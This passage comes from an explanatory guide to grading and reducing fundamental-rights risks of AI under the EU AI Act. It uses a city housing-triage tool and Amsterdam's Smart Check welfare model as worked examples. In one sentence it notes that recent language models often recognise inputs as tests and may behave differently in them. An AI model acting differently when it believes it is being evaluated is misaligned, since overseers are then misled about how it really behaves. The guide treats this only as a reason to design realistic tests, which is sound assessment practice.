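| Private and family life | Very high → high | Low → low | Medium → medium |
| Data protection | High → medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |
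| Non-discrimination | High → medium | Medium → medium | Medium → medium |

The discussion led the team to improve the design. Only tutors would see individual predictions, while teachers would see totals for their classes. The team removed the students' own dashboards because a colour showing predicted failure could cause them stress. It also left out health data, and noticed that the system would have no data on events such as a death in the family.

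The grades themselves are less convincing. For three of the four rights, the overall grade stayed at medium although the team thought the likelihood had fallen, so the last column does not show most of the improvement. The participants also found it particularly hard to estimate what risk would remain.

The team also counted exposure inconsistently. Under both dignity and non-discrimination, it worried that the algorithm would ignore facts that mattered for some students. It rated exposure low for dignity because it counted only the students with missing information, but very high for non-discrimination because it counted every student the algorithm would assess. Either count is defensible, but counting every student for dignity as well would have raised the likelihood from medium to very high.

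Two other decisions are questionable. The team graded dignity like any other right, without first deciding whether the platform would violate it when working as intended. It also concluded that the platform wouldn't affect the right to education, because it doesn't restrict access to university. But a tutor who expects a student to fail may make less effort to help her. To their credit, Mantelero and colleagues present the cases as the participants wrote them and don't call them examples of best practice.

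### How HUDERIA grades severity

HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's method, assesses severity using three factors from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. *Scale* is how grave the harm is, *scope* is how many people it affects, and *reversibility* is how fully those people can be restored to their earlier position. Probability is a separate factor.

HUDERIA's scale and reversibility roughly match gravity and effort in the Catalan model. The main difference is that the number of people affected raises severity in HUDERIA but likelihood in the Catalan model. An assessor who takes the severity grade from one method and the likelihood grade from the other could therefore count the number of people twice or leave it out.

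The housing office can avoid two problems by recording the number of people affected separately from severity and likelihood. If the number counts towards severity, a harm to one family can look mild because it happens to nobody else, even though a night in a car is just as bad for them. If it counts towards likelihood, a harm that is certain to affect a small group can look unlikely.

*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal for HUDERIA, added points for gravity, the number of people affected and likelihood to get a single index. The total is convenient for sorting a long list of harms, but a reader can't tell from it whether a harm is grave or merely common.

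### Likely for whom, and over what period?

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) argue in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the terms "probability", "severity" and "combination" in the Act's definition of risk are open to several interpretations.

Their example for probability is a weather forecast that gives a 40% chance of rain. This could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar days in the past. It could also mean that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain, or that it will certainly rain, but only over 40% of the region. The same number describes a different event in each case. With an AI system, the event could be harm from one particular interaction, which is usually unlikely, or harm from at least one interaction during the year, which may be very likely.

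Suppose the city tests its housing tool before launch and finds that the model ranks 6% of urgent cases too low. The city handles 2,000 urgent cases a year, so the model would rank 120 of them too low. The caseworkers, who have three minutes per file, catch a quarter of these mistakes, or 30. The other 90 households wait although they urgently need a place to stay. The table shows five ways of stating how likely this harm is, assuming the mistakes occur independently and the applications arrive evenly over 250 working days.

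| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| A given application is urgent, and its low rank goes unnoticed | 0.9% |
| A given urgent household gets a low rank that goes unnoticed | 4.5% |
| It happens to at least one household on a given working day | 31% |
| It happens to at least one household in a given working week | 84% |
| It happens to at least one household within a year | Practically 100% |

All five rows describe the same 90 households. On the Catalan scale, the harm is "unlikely" in the first row and "very likely" in the last. Exposure is just as flexible, because the office could count either the few households the model misranks or all the urgent households it could misrank. By combining these choices, an assessor can give the harm either the lowest or the highest grade for likelihood without getting any fact wrong.

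For an applicant, the second row is the most useful. The first row includes 8,000 non-urgent applications, where this harm can't occur, and so makes the risk look five times smaller. For the manager planning emergency beds, the most useful figure is 90 a year, or about one household every three working days. The office should report both figures and break the 4.5% down by group, such as people who write in a second language.

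### Why multiplying grades misleads

Once an assessor has estimated severity and likelihood, the obvious way to combine them is to multiply. Gasiola and colleagues give the standard formula for *expected risk*:

Expected risk = Σ P(E) × s(E)

Here E is a possible event, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is the severity of the harm it would cause. The symbol Σ means that the assessor multiplies P(E) by s(E) for every possible event and adds up the results. If there is a 30% chance of losing €1,000 and a 70% chance of losing nothing, the expected loss is 0.3 × 1,000 + 0.7 × 0, or €300.

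The formula works for euros because €1,000 is ten times as much as €100. For the housing tool, someone would have to make up the unit. Suppose each of the 8,000 non-urgent households gets a curt letter, which counts as one point of harm. The letters contribute 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points per application. If an urgent household's wrongful wait counts as 50 points, the waits contribute 0.009 × 50 = 0.45, and the letters look like the bigger problem. If it counts as 100 points, the waits contribute 0.9 and look worse. The ranking depends on which value is chosen, and no test can establish whether a night in a car is as bad as 50 curt letters or 100.

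Many organisations multiply ordinal grades instead, which hides the invented unit. On scales from 1 to 4, a harm with severity 4 and likelihood 1 scores 4, and so does a harm with severity 1 and likelihood 4. In the housing office, the first could be that a violent partner kills a woman while she waits, and the second that the software misspells applicants' names. Sorting by score would rank them as equally urgent.

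The scores are also arbitrary. They depend on which numbers the office chose as labels, so they aren't measurements. The grades only show an order, so the office could just as well label the four levels of severity 1, 2, 3 and 10. The woman's death would then score 10 and the misspelled names still 4, although neither harm has changed.

A matrix is better than multiplication because its designers choose a grade for each combination of severity and likelihood, and others can dispute their choices. Different risks can still get the same grade. In the university case, a very likely but minor intrusion into students' privacy got the same overall grade as a likely and more serious risk of discrimination. In a 2008 paper, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed mathematically that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of pairs of hazards, and can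 give the same rating to risks of very different sizes. The assessor should therefore always report the severity and the likelihood alongside the overall grade.

### Severity first

Even if everyone agreed on the units, the AI Ethics Impact Group's objection to expected risk would remain: multiplying severity by probability can equate a rare catastrophe with a common nuisance. Gasiola and colleagues make a similar point and favour a "severity-first" approach, in which the assessor grades the severity of every harm, sets a threshold, and estimates probabilities only for the harms above it. An assessor who started with probability would drop the rare catastrophes before considering how bad they were.

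Gasiola and colleagues argue that the AI Act already puts severity first. For example, it bans the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions, without requiring anyone to calculate how often the technology would harm somebody. Annex III lists uses that could have a severe impact, and a low probability of harm matters only afterwards, when a provider tries to show that its system poses no significant risk. This is a plausible reading of how the lawmakers sorted AI systems, although the Act's definition of risk doesn't put severity first. Gasiola and colleagues would also weigh the system's purpose and the costs of regulation, which affect what risk to accept rather than how large the risk is.

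An advantage of severity-first ranking for the housing tool is that the office would investigate the danger to people living with violent partners even if it expected only one such case in several years. Probabilities for rare events are often little better than guesses, and with this ranking a low guess doesn't remove the harm from the list.

A severity threshold applied to single events can miss small harms that add up. Gasiola and colleagues themselves mention social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but thousands of posts may affect it a lot. The housing office has a similar problem if every contact with the city is slightly humiliating, so it should also grade the severity of what one person experiences over a year.

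### Risk hacking

An organisation that has to grade its own application benefits from a low grade, which usually means fewer duties. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for providers or deployers choosing the interpretation of risk that suits them. The vendor of the housing tool could do this without any false data, by reporting a 0.9% probability of harm and leaving out the other four rows of the table.

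Collecting too little data can have the same effect. Frequentists estimate probabilities from observed frequencies, so a harm that never appears in the data may get a probability of zero. Gasiola and colleagues point out that this rewards a provider for not looking for harms. The model misranks 6% of urgent files, but if the vendor tests only 20 of them, there is a 29% chance that the model will rank them all correctly. The vendor could then report that it had found no errors.

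If a test of 20 files finds no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 14%, or 280 urgent households a year, at the usual 95% confidence level. The city can protect itself by using this upper limit as its estimate. Doing so deliberately overestimates the risk, and Gasiola and colleagues mention it as the cautious option. It also gives a vendor that wants a lower figure a reason to test more files. The city could instead use a Bayesian estimate, which starts from an assumption about the error rate and adjusts it as results come in. This also avoids an estimate of zero when a small test finds no errors, but the vendor might choose a convenient starting assumption.

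Gasiola and colleagues recommend requiring estimates under several interpretations, and warn against leaving the method to providers and deployers. The AI Act leaves much of the method to them, since neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines so far contain a specific way to calculate risk. Until one exists, the city should write down how it defines the event, the population and the period before it sees any test results, and put the same definitions in its contract with the vendor.

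### Can anyone measure harm to a right?

Some legal scholars think that grading risks to rights is a mistake in principle. Among the best known are Karen Yeung and Lee Bygrave, who wrote about European data protection law in 2022. As Gasiola and colleagues describe their view, fundamental rights are moral boundaries on what public and private bodies may do, and a body has either crossed a boundary or not. On this view, a city that reports a "medium risk to non-discrimination" has misunderstood what a right is.

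Malgieri and Santos reply that rights can be affected to many degrees, on a spectrum from ordinary social contact to outright violation. A neighbour who glances through a tenant's window, a landlord who reads her post and a stranger who hides a camera in her bedroom all affect her privacy, but not equally. Malgieri and Santos want to keep the focus on rights and still measure how serious an interference is.

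Courts already make such comparisons. To decide whether a restriction of a right is proportionate, EU judges have to consider how serious the restriction is. Gasiola and colleagues add that whenever a court lets one right outweigh another, it ranks the two for that case, and that someone who studied enough judgments could work out a ranking of rights. Judges sometimes even measure harm in money. The EU's General Court, for example, ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a man whose personal data it had unlawfully transferred to a country outside the EU.

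That reply shows that interferences with rights can be compared, but it doesn't justify adding them up. A court award of €400 compensates one man for a wrong without permitting the Commission to do the same to everyone else for €400 each. A ranking drawn from court judgments also doesn't show how many minor interferences are as bad as one grave one. When the Commission prepared the AI Act, it concluded that the effects on fundamental rights could not be quantified, at least not in money.

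An assessor's grades deserve less trust than a court's judgment, even if she uses the same criteria. A court usually rules after the event, on evidence from both sides, and can hear from the person who complains. An assessor has to predict the harm, often without meeting anyone who will suffer it.

The housing office can combine both views. It should treat unlawful discrimination as a yes-or-no matter, like a violation of dignity, and use grades to decide which of the remaining harms to investigate and reduce first. It then never has to use a grade to judge whether a violation is small enough to ignore.

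### Do assessors agree with each other?

A grade is of little use if another assessor would give a different one. The Catalan model relies on expert judgement, and Mantelero and colleagues had several people review each case. An expert inside the organisation, usually its data protection officer, drafted the assessment and discussed it with a specialist. A group from all the participating organisations then debated it, and the organisation's own experts finalised it. People with the right background could finish a first round in two or three meetings of three hours. The university team said the group brought in new perspectives, but the guide doesn't show how much the participants' grades differed.

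Research on other kinds of risk suggests that estimates of severity and likelihood may be unreliable. In a 2013 study by David Ball and John Watt, people used a risk matrix to rate hazards in public leisure activities. Different assessors gave the same hazard vastly different ratings, and the ratings remained widely scattered even after long reflection. Ball and Watt traced the differences to people's beliefs and worldviews, so training alone would probably not remove them.

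Vague words make this worse. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. They had all agreed to the sentence without noticing that they understood it differently. People using the Catalan grade "may happen" could make the same mistake.

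Attaching numbers to words like "likely" helps to some extent. In a 2014 study by David Budescu and colleagues across 24 countries, readers' interpretations of the probability terms in UN climate reports came closer to the intended meaning when the text gave a numerical range next to each term. The housing office could likewise define "likely" as, say, more than one urgent household in ten per year. This wouldn't help with severity, for which the office needs descriptions of actual cases.

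The office can also check with little effort how much its assessors disagree. Three people, including someone from a shelter or a former applicant, grade each harm separately before they discuss it. If two choose "medium" and one chooses "very high", they shouldn't settle on "high" as a compromise, because the third person may know something the others don't, for example that a family without an address can lose its place at the local school. If the three still disagree after the discussion, the record should show all the grades and the reasons for them.

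### The initial risk of the housing tool

The city's current design includes the caseworkers' three-minute check, so the initial risk is based on the 90 mistakes that remain after it. The office should also record the 120 mistakes present before the check, because the lower figure assumes that caseworkers will still catch a quarter of them when they are busy.

Some of the 90 households can stay with relatives for a few more days, while others have to sleep in a car or stay with a violent partner. The office doesn't yet know how many belong to each group, so it should grade their situations separately. Following the Catalan rule, it should also give each right its own line, even if the same late placement appears in several. This doesn't count any household twice, since nobody adds the lines together.

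| Right | Possible harm | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing assistance | An urgent household waits in a safe place | Medium or high, depending on costs and health | Part of the 90 a year; exact number unknown |
| Housing assistance | An urgent household waits without a safe place | Very high | Part of the 90 a year; exact number unknown |
| Physical and mental integrity | A violent partner injures an applicant while she waits | Very high | Unknown |
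| Non-discrimination | The model misranks people who write in a second language more often than others | High or very high | Unknown until the office compares error rates |
| Private life and data protection | A violent partner reads what an applicant told the office | Very high | Unknown |

Most of the likelihoods are unknown, and the office should treat them as high until it has better evidence. Some of that evidence is easy to get, because the office already has the files the model got wrong during testing. An experienced caseworker could read them in a day or two and note where each household would have slept as a result of the mistake.

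## Reducing the risk and showing that it has fallen

The housing office estimates that 90 urgent households a year wait because the model ranks them too low and no caseworker notices. It could try to prevent this in many ways, from abandoning the model to putting a warning on the caseworker's screen. Some kinds of measure are much more reliable than others, and safety engineers would try those first.

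### The order of measures

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2016), an infographic from the US institute for safety at work, ranks eliminating a hazard first, followed by replacing it with something safer, engineering controls such as a guard on a saw, working rules, and protective equipment. NIOSH considers the first three more effective because they need little human action. A guard protects even a tired worker, while a warning sign helps only those who read and remember it.

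For an AI application, the order has four steps:

1. *Drop the use.* The office goes back to ranking by hand, or keeps the ranking but switches off the drafted reasons.
2. *Redesign.* The form asks until what date the household can safely stay where it is, and a fixed rule moves anyone close to that date to the top, whatever rank the model gives them.
3. *Add safeguards.* A caseworker reads the low-ranked files before anyone has to wait because of them.
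4. *Inform and train.* A notice on the screen reminds caseworkers that the model makes mistakes, and new staff learn which mistakes are common.

If the city stops using the application, it removes only the harm that the application adds, so the fair comparison is with the best alternative the city can afford, such as having experienced staff skim all 40 files every morning.

The European Commission's *Article 9* gives the AI Act's version of the order, which will bind providers of high-risk systems. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then control the risks they can't eliminate, and inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The list doesn't include dropping the use, which is unsurprising because the duty falls on companies that sell these systems. The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design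 or technical information, so it leaves the city to deal with the caseworker's three minutes per file.

A warning is the weakest measure because it leaves the mistake in place and relies on someone to catch it. The family waits unless the caseworker notices the warning, believes it, recognises that this file is affected and has time to act. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), an exploratory study of disclaimers on AI answers, raises two further problems. People who see the same warning repeatedly may stop noticing it, and others may take it as a sign of honesty and trust the system more.

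Letting the caseworker change a rank with one click would probably achieve more than a banner telling her to be careful, because a warning doesn't make it easier to disagree with the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort.

If the office uses a warning, it should be specific. A notice that appears only on very short applications, which the model often misranks, is more useful than one that appears on every file.

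*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the measures against overreliance on AI into those that make people consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Hiding the model's reasons until the caseworker has read the application is in the first group, and showing her the model's error rate is in the second. Hiding the reasons is probably the better choice here, since she can't tell from an average error rate which of today's 40 files the model got wrong.

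Any measure can create a new harm. If the form asks everyone for a date, a woman with a violent partner may leave the box empty and be ranked lower as a result. The office should therefore review its list of harms after each change.

### From risks down to criteria, and from measures up to an argument

To show that the measures work, the office can follow the two phases of the Fraunhofer catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues. In the first phase, the assessor identifies the application's specific risks in each dimension with a medium or high protection need. She then sets objectives, which describe when the remaining risk would be acceptable, and chooses criteria for checking whether the application meets them.

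Where possible, a criterion is a number with a target range and a reason why that range suits the use. The BLEU score, for example, rates from 0 to 100 how closely a machine translation matches a human one. Poretschkin and colleagues mention a recommended score of at least 35 for translating social media posts and at least 45 for medical letters. They set no general minimums themselves, because a minimum that suits one application would be too low or too strict for another.

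In the second phase, the developer documents measures concerning the data, the AI component, the surrounding software and the operation of the application. Depending on the measure, the proof is a written justification, a test report or a description of a process. The assessor then uses this material to build a *safeguarding argument* that the application meets the criteria, first for one risk area, then for the whole dimension and finally across all dimensions. An application doesn't automatically fail if it misses a criterion, but the assessor has to record the miss and consider it at the next level.

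| Step | What the housing office writes |
|---|---|
| Risk | The model ranks an urgent household too low and nobody notices |
| Objective | No household loses a safe place to stay because of its rank |
| Criteria | Limits on the share of urgent cases ranked too low and on the share of those mistakes that caseworkers miss, for each group of applicants |
| Measures | The new question and rule; more reading time for low-ranked files; the applicant's own words before the model's reasons |
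| Proof | Tests of the model and of the caseworkers |

The office should set its limits before it sees any results. If it first measures an error rate of 2%, it will be tempted to set the limit at 2%. Article 9 similarly requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand.

The catalogue is too lenient before launch, when Poretschkin and colleagues mainly consider whether the planned processes would be sufficient, not whether anyone carries them out. An application can therefore pass partly on the basis of plans that nobody has carried out. The housing office should give little credit for a planned safeguard until the office has tried it with real staff.

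### Testing the housing tool before and after

In the office's first test, the tool ranked 30 of 500 urgent cases too low. The vendor and the city then made the changes listed in the table. They ran a second test with 500 other urgent cases, chosen in the same way, that the vendor had never seen. The tool ranked 10 of these too low. The office also sorted the second test's results by whether the applicant was a native German speaker.

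| Urgent test cases | Ranked too low | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, before the changes | 30 of 500 | 6% | 4.2–8.4% |
| All, after the changes | 10 of 500 | 2% | 1.1–3.6% |
| Non-native speakers, after | 4 of 60 | 6.7% | 2.6–15.9% |
| Everyone else, after | 6 of 440 | 1.4% | 0.6–2.9% |

The intervals show the uncertainty in the test's estimates, since another 500 files could have contained a few more or a few fewer of the kind that the model often gets wrong. The method used to calculate a 95% interval gives a range that includes the true rate in about 95 out of 100 such tests. The intervals for all cases before and after the changes don't overlap, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the improvement. But the true rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 1.1% to 3.6%, or 22 to 72 urgent households a year.

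A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which applications were sampled. If advice workers had helped to write most of the 500 applications, the interval would be just as narrow, but the tool might do much worse with people who write their own.

The office also has to count how often the tool ranks less urgent households too high. A tool that rated every household as urgent would never rank an urgent one too low, but it would be useless. The office should place the test files in ordinary daily lists and check how many less urgent households end up above them.

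The tool probably makes mistakes more often with non-native speakers, although the size of the difference is still unknown. Sixty cases are too few to measure their error rate precisely, and its interval slightly overlaps with the one for everyone else. Even so, if the tool were equally good for both groups, there would be only about a 2% chance of four or more of the ten mistakes falling among these 60 people. The office should test several hundred more applications from non-native speakers.

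The office can't tell whether the changes helped non-native speakers, because it didn't sort the files in the first test by language. Their error rate is now about what the overall rate was before the changes. The office still has those 500 files, so someone should sort them.

Suppose that the vendor fixes this too and that a third test of 500 cases finds no mistakes. The upper limit for the true error rate is now about 0.6%, compared with 14% after a clean test of only 20 files. If the true rate were 0.6%, the chance of 500 cases in a row without a mistake would be 0.994 to the power of 500, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a test without mistakes is three divided by the number of cases. At an error rate of 0.6%, 12 urgent households a year would still get too low a rank. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the office would need about 3,000 cases without a mistake, which is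 more than all the urgent applications it receives in a year. Testing alone could never show that an event as rare as a killing won't happen.

### Planting errors to test the caseworkers

The caseworkers' check is part of the application, so it needs its own test. The office can take old urgent files, give them a low rank with plausible reasons for it, and slip them into the daily list. It then counts how many the caseworkers catch. Airports test their screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray pictures of passengers' bags.

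The planted mistakes should resemble the ones the model really makes, so the 40 files it got wrong in the two tests are a good source. Obvious mistakes, such as putting a homeless family at the bottom of the list, would make the caseworkers look better at catching errors than they are. Caseworkers should know that the office plants errors, but not when. Managers shouldn't use the results to judge individuals, because caseworkers will then spend their time hunting for planted files.

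Planting errors too often also makes people more alert. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures for an object missed it 7% of the time when half the pictures contained it, but 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. After the changes, the housing tool ranks about 40 urgent households too low among 10,000 applications a year, or one file in 250. One planted error a day would be about six times as frequent. A test that planted errors at the natural rate would take many months, so a test before launch will probably overstate somewhat how many errors caseworkers catch.

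The housing office should also count caught errors as a share of planted errors. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathology experts working with an AI, the experts gave up a correct judgement because of wrong advice in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the advice was right, so 7% isn't the share of wrong advice that they followed. Time pressure didn't make these reversals more frequent, but it made the experts' errors larger, so the office should record how long each household would have waited.

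In the office's test, the caseworkers caught half of the planted errors, compared with a quarter of the model's mistakes before the changes. Combining this result with the second test of the model gives an estimate of the residual risk, assuming that next year's urgent applicants will include the same share of non-native speakers as the test.

| Per year | Non-native speakers | Everyone else | All |
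|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent households | 240 | 1,760 | 2,000 |
| Ranked too low by the tool | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Still unnoticed after the caseworker's check | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Unnoticed, as a share of urgent households | 3.3% | 0.7% | 1% |

The number of urgent households left waiting unnoticed has fallen from 90 to about 20. If only the caseworkers had improved, 60 would remain, and if only the model had improved, 30 would, so redesigning the model reduced the number more than the caseworkers' safeguard did. But non-native speakers make up 12% of urgent households and 40% of those still unnoticed, which makes them about five times as likely to be overlooked as other urgent households. The harm to each household that is still overlooked is as severe as before.

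### How to attack the argument

Engineers who build dangerous machines often divide a safeguarding argument into claims, evidence and arguments. The office's *claim* is that about 1% of urgent households are now ranked too low without anyone noticing. Its *evidence* is the second test and the planted errors. The *argument* is the reasoning that connects them. The tool ranks 2% of urgent households too low and caseworkers catch half of these errors, so 1% remain. People tend not to write the argument down because it seems obvious, but it is often the easiest part to attack.

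The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of attack. A *rebutting* attack gives a reason to think that the claim is false. A shelter might report, for example, that five urgent families went unnoticed last month, which is far more than 20 a year. An *undercutting* attack gives a reason to think that the evidence doesn't support the claim, whether or not it happens to be true. The office's argument has at least three weak points of this kind:

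- Somebody had to decide which test cases were urgent. If experienced staff made that decision from the files, then households whose danger nobody has ever recognised are missing from the test.
- The calculation assumes that caseworkers catch half of the mistakes in both groups. They may catch fewer when an applicant's German is hard to follow, and then more than eight non-native speakers would remain.
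- "Half" is also an estimate. If the office had planted 40 errors and the caseworkers had caught 20, the 95% interval would run from about 35% to 65%.

People are badly placed to find such problems in their own arguments. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Engineers had recently completed a "safety case" for the plane, a long document arguing that it was safe to fly. In an official review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the document "a lamentable job". Many of the people involved had assumed the plane was safe because it had been flying for decades, so they treated the safety case as paperwork.

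The city should appoint someone with access to the test files and nothing to gain from the launch to challenge its argument. For each piece of evidence, this person can first ask whether it would look different if the claim were false. The record should include every objection that nobody could answer.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that screened applications for welfare benefits, more thoroughly than most cities would, but the tests still turned out to be a poor guide. Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, analysed the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. As Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains, data protection law barred the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests on the real data and returned the totals.

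Before Smart Check, caseworkers in Amsterdam decided which welfare applications needed an investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements and visit people at home, and more than half of their investigations of these applications found nothing wrong. Smart Check was supposed to take over the first screening, send fewer people to the investigators and find more real problems. It calculated a risk score from 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged everyone who scored above 0.56. The city left out gender and nationality and chose a type of model whose scores people can trace. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the model learned from 3,400 past investigations.

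The city had to choose a definition of fairness. In one of its data sets, the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch applicants, which looks like bias against foreigners. But among the people it flagged, 39.6% of the Dutch and 33.3% of the non-Dutch were flagged wrongly, which looks like bias against the Dutch. Lighthouse Reports points out that a model can't satisfy all such definitions at once if the groups differ in how often their applications need investigating. The city chose the first measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unnecessary investigations evenly.

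It also checked its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model.

| Who did the screening | Who was more likely to face a wrongful flag |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| First model, in tests | Men (by 14%), non-Dutch nationals (by 30%) and people with a non-Western nationality (almost twice as likely) |
| Corrected model, in tests | Hardly any difference by nationality |
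| Corrected model, in the pilot | Women (by 22%) and Dutch nationals |

To correct the model, the city changed how much weight each past application had in training. Among applications that had deserved an investigation, it gave more weight to those from people with a Western nationality and less to the others. Among applications that hadn't deserved one, it did the reverse. The gap by nationality almost disappeared, but the gap between parents and non-parents grew, and the city hadn't checked for that. This danger was already known, since a study Goedhart completed at the City of Amsterdam in 2020 had concluded that fairness formulas don't always achieve their intended result, according to CBS's *Research into fair and explainable algorithms*.

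In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model was biased again, this time in the opposite direction. According to Lighthouse Reports, it also sent more people to investigators than the caseworkers had, and was barely better at finding applications that warranted investigation.

The training data is probably one reason for the extra investigations. More than half of the cases in it had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If seven in 100 applications need investigating and a model wrongly flags a quarter of the others, it flags about 23 people unnecessarily and at most seven correctly. A higher threshold would have reduced this problem. Nobody has fully explained why the bias reversed. Chance may have contributed, since only some of the 1,600 applicants were wrongly flagged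 and the city then divided those into groups, leaving small numbers to compare.

Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the model appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms, and that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports has published its code and the totals behind its figures, so its account is easier to check. But its analysis has limits too, because the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. The model also completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two for bias.

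In November 2023 the responsible city official, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the project because the city couldn't rule out discrimination with certainty. No test could have met that condition, for the same reason that 500 cases without a mistake don't prove an error rate of zero. The decision was still reasonable, because the city had promised a model that was fairer and more accurate than its staff, and it couldn't convincingly show either after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

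But stopping didn't remove the risk, because the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions, by its own analysis, were biased against women and Dutch nationals. The Participation Council, through which benefit recipients and their advocates advised the city, had wanted the city to stop much earlier. In March 2022 it called the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, such as age, and carried on. Hans de Zwart, an adviser who also opposed the project, asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but hadn't applied.

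The housing office should keep the comparison that Amsterdam lost. For the first few weeks, caseworkers could rank every file by hand without seeing the model's rank, and the office could act on their ranking alone. Comparing the two rankings would show how the model handles current applications before any family has to wait because of it.

### Weak evidence

Smart Check was well documented. Its entry in the Dutch public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a human rights assessment, an ethical guide, work instructions and training against automation bias. None of these could show how the model would treat applicants in the summer of 2023. The entry also describes the model as fairer and more accurate than the staff, and still did so after an update in September 2025, almost two years after the city had stopped the project.

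A vendor's own benchmark is somewhat better evidence than a policy, but the vendor chose the questions, the data and which results to publish. Even a fair benchmark usually tests the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 diagnosed well by itself, but giving doctors access to it didn't significantly improve their diagnoses. Similarly, a vendor's figures can't show how many mistakes a hurried caseworker will catch. Poretschkin and colleagues suggest that independent experts run their own tests instead of relying on the developer's results, which makes the assessment more trustworthy. If the city can't afford a full independent test, it can at least choose the test files itself and keep them from the vendor.

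Tests in a different setting can overstate or understate a risk. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Many of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and earned more by hurrying. The effect was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real job. A laboratory result might therefore overstate automation bias among the housing office's caseworkers, or understate it if the participants had a quiet room and as much time as they wanted.

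The model may behave differently in a test, because recent language models often identify an input as a likely test. The office should make its test files look like real applications, with the usual typing errors and missing pages, and send them through the same software at the same time of day as real ones.

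## Deciding whether the remaining risk may be accepted

After the changes to the housing tool, about 20 urgent households a year will still wait because the tool ranks them too low and no caseworker notices. The office also tested two ways of working without a model. Caseworkers who rank by hand, as they do now, miss about 80 urgent households a year. With a one-page paper checklist that asks about things like moving-out dates and violence at home, they would miss about 35. The tool misses the fewest, but the city still has to decide whether it may launch a tool that it expects to fail about 20 urgent households a year.

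### What the law and the draft standard require

Under Article 9(5) of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a provider must reduce risks until what remains "is judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system overall. The article doesn't define what makes a risk acceptable or specify who judges it. Article 27 doesn't even require deployers to decide whether the risks they have described are acceptable, so the city could file a complete assessment that mentions the 20 households without judging whether the risk to them is acceptable.

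*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the Act's requirements into questions for companies, including how they define "acceptable residual risk". Many companies will struggle to answer. The EU's rights agency, FRA, interviewed providers, deployers and experts and found that many people working with high-risk AI don't know how to assess or reduce risks to rights systematically.

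The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released prEN 18228, a draft standard for Article 9, in May 2026. Public comments in Germany closed on 11 November, according to DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* lists 30 March 2027 as the publication date. The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

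That sentence is nearly identical to one in ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk management standard for products such as pacemakers. Leaving the level open is easier to defend for a pacemaker, because the patient who bears the risk also gets the benefit. When the housing tool ranks a household too low, that household is harmed and the households that move up benefit.

The draft's definition of harm, reproduced by iTeh Standards, includes any interference with a fundamental right, even one that causes no detriment. The draft also separates *absolute* rights, which nobody may ever limit, from *qualified* rights, which the law allows others to interfere with under certain conditions. A provider therefore can't set an acceptable rate of violations for an absolute right. According to DIN, a non-binding annex covers how to set criteria for interferences with rights, including who has to respect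 a right and how strongly the law protects it.

Its definition of acceptable risk is less helpful. A risk is acceptable if people accept it in a given context "based on the current values of society". But one purpose of fundamental rights is to protect people whom society currently doesn't value much. If most residents didn't mind the tool overlooking foreigners, that wouldn't make it acceptable. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites a finding by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that no other standard of this kind has to cover fundamental rights in the way the AI Act requires. The bodies that check products against such standards will have little experience to draw on.

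### Fixed limits and "reasonably practicable"

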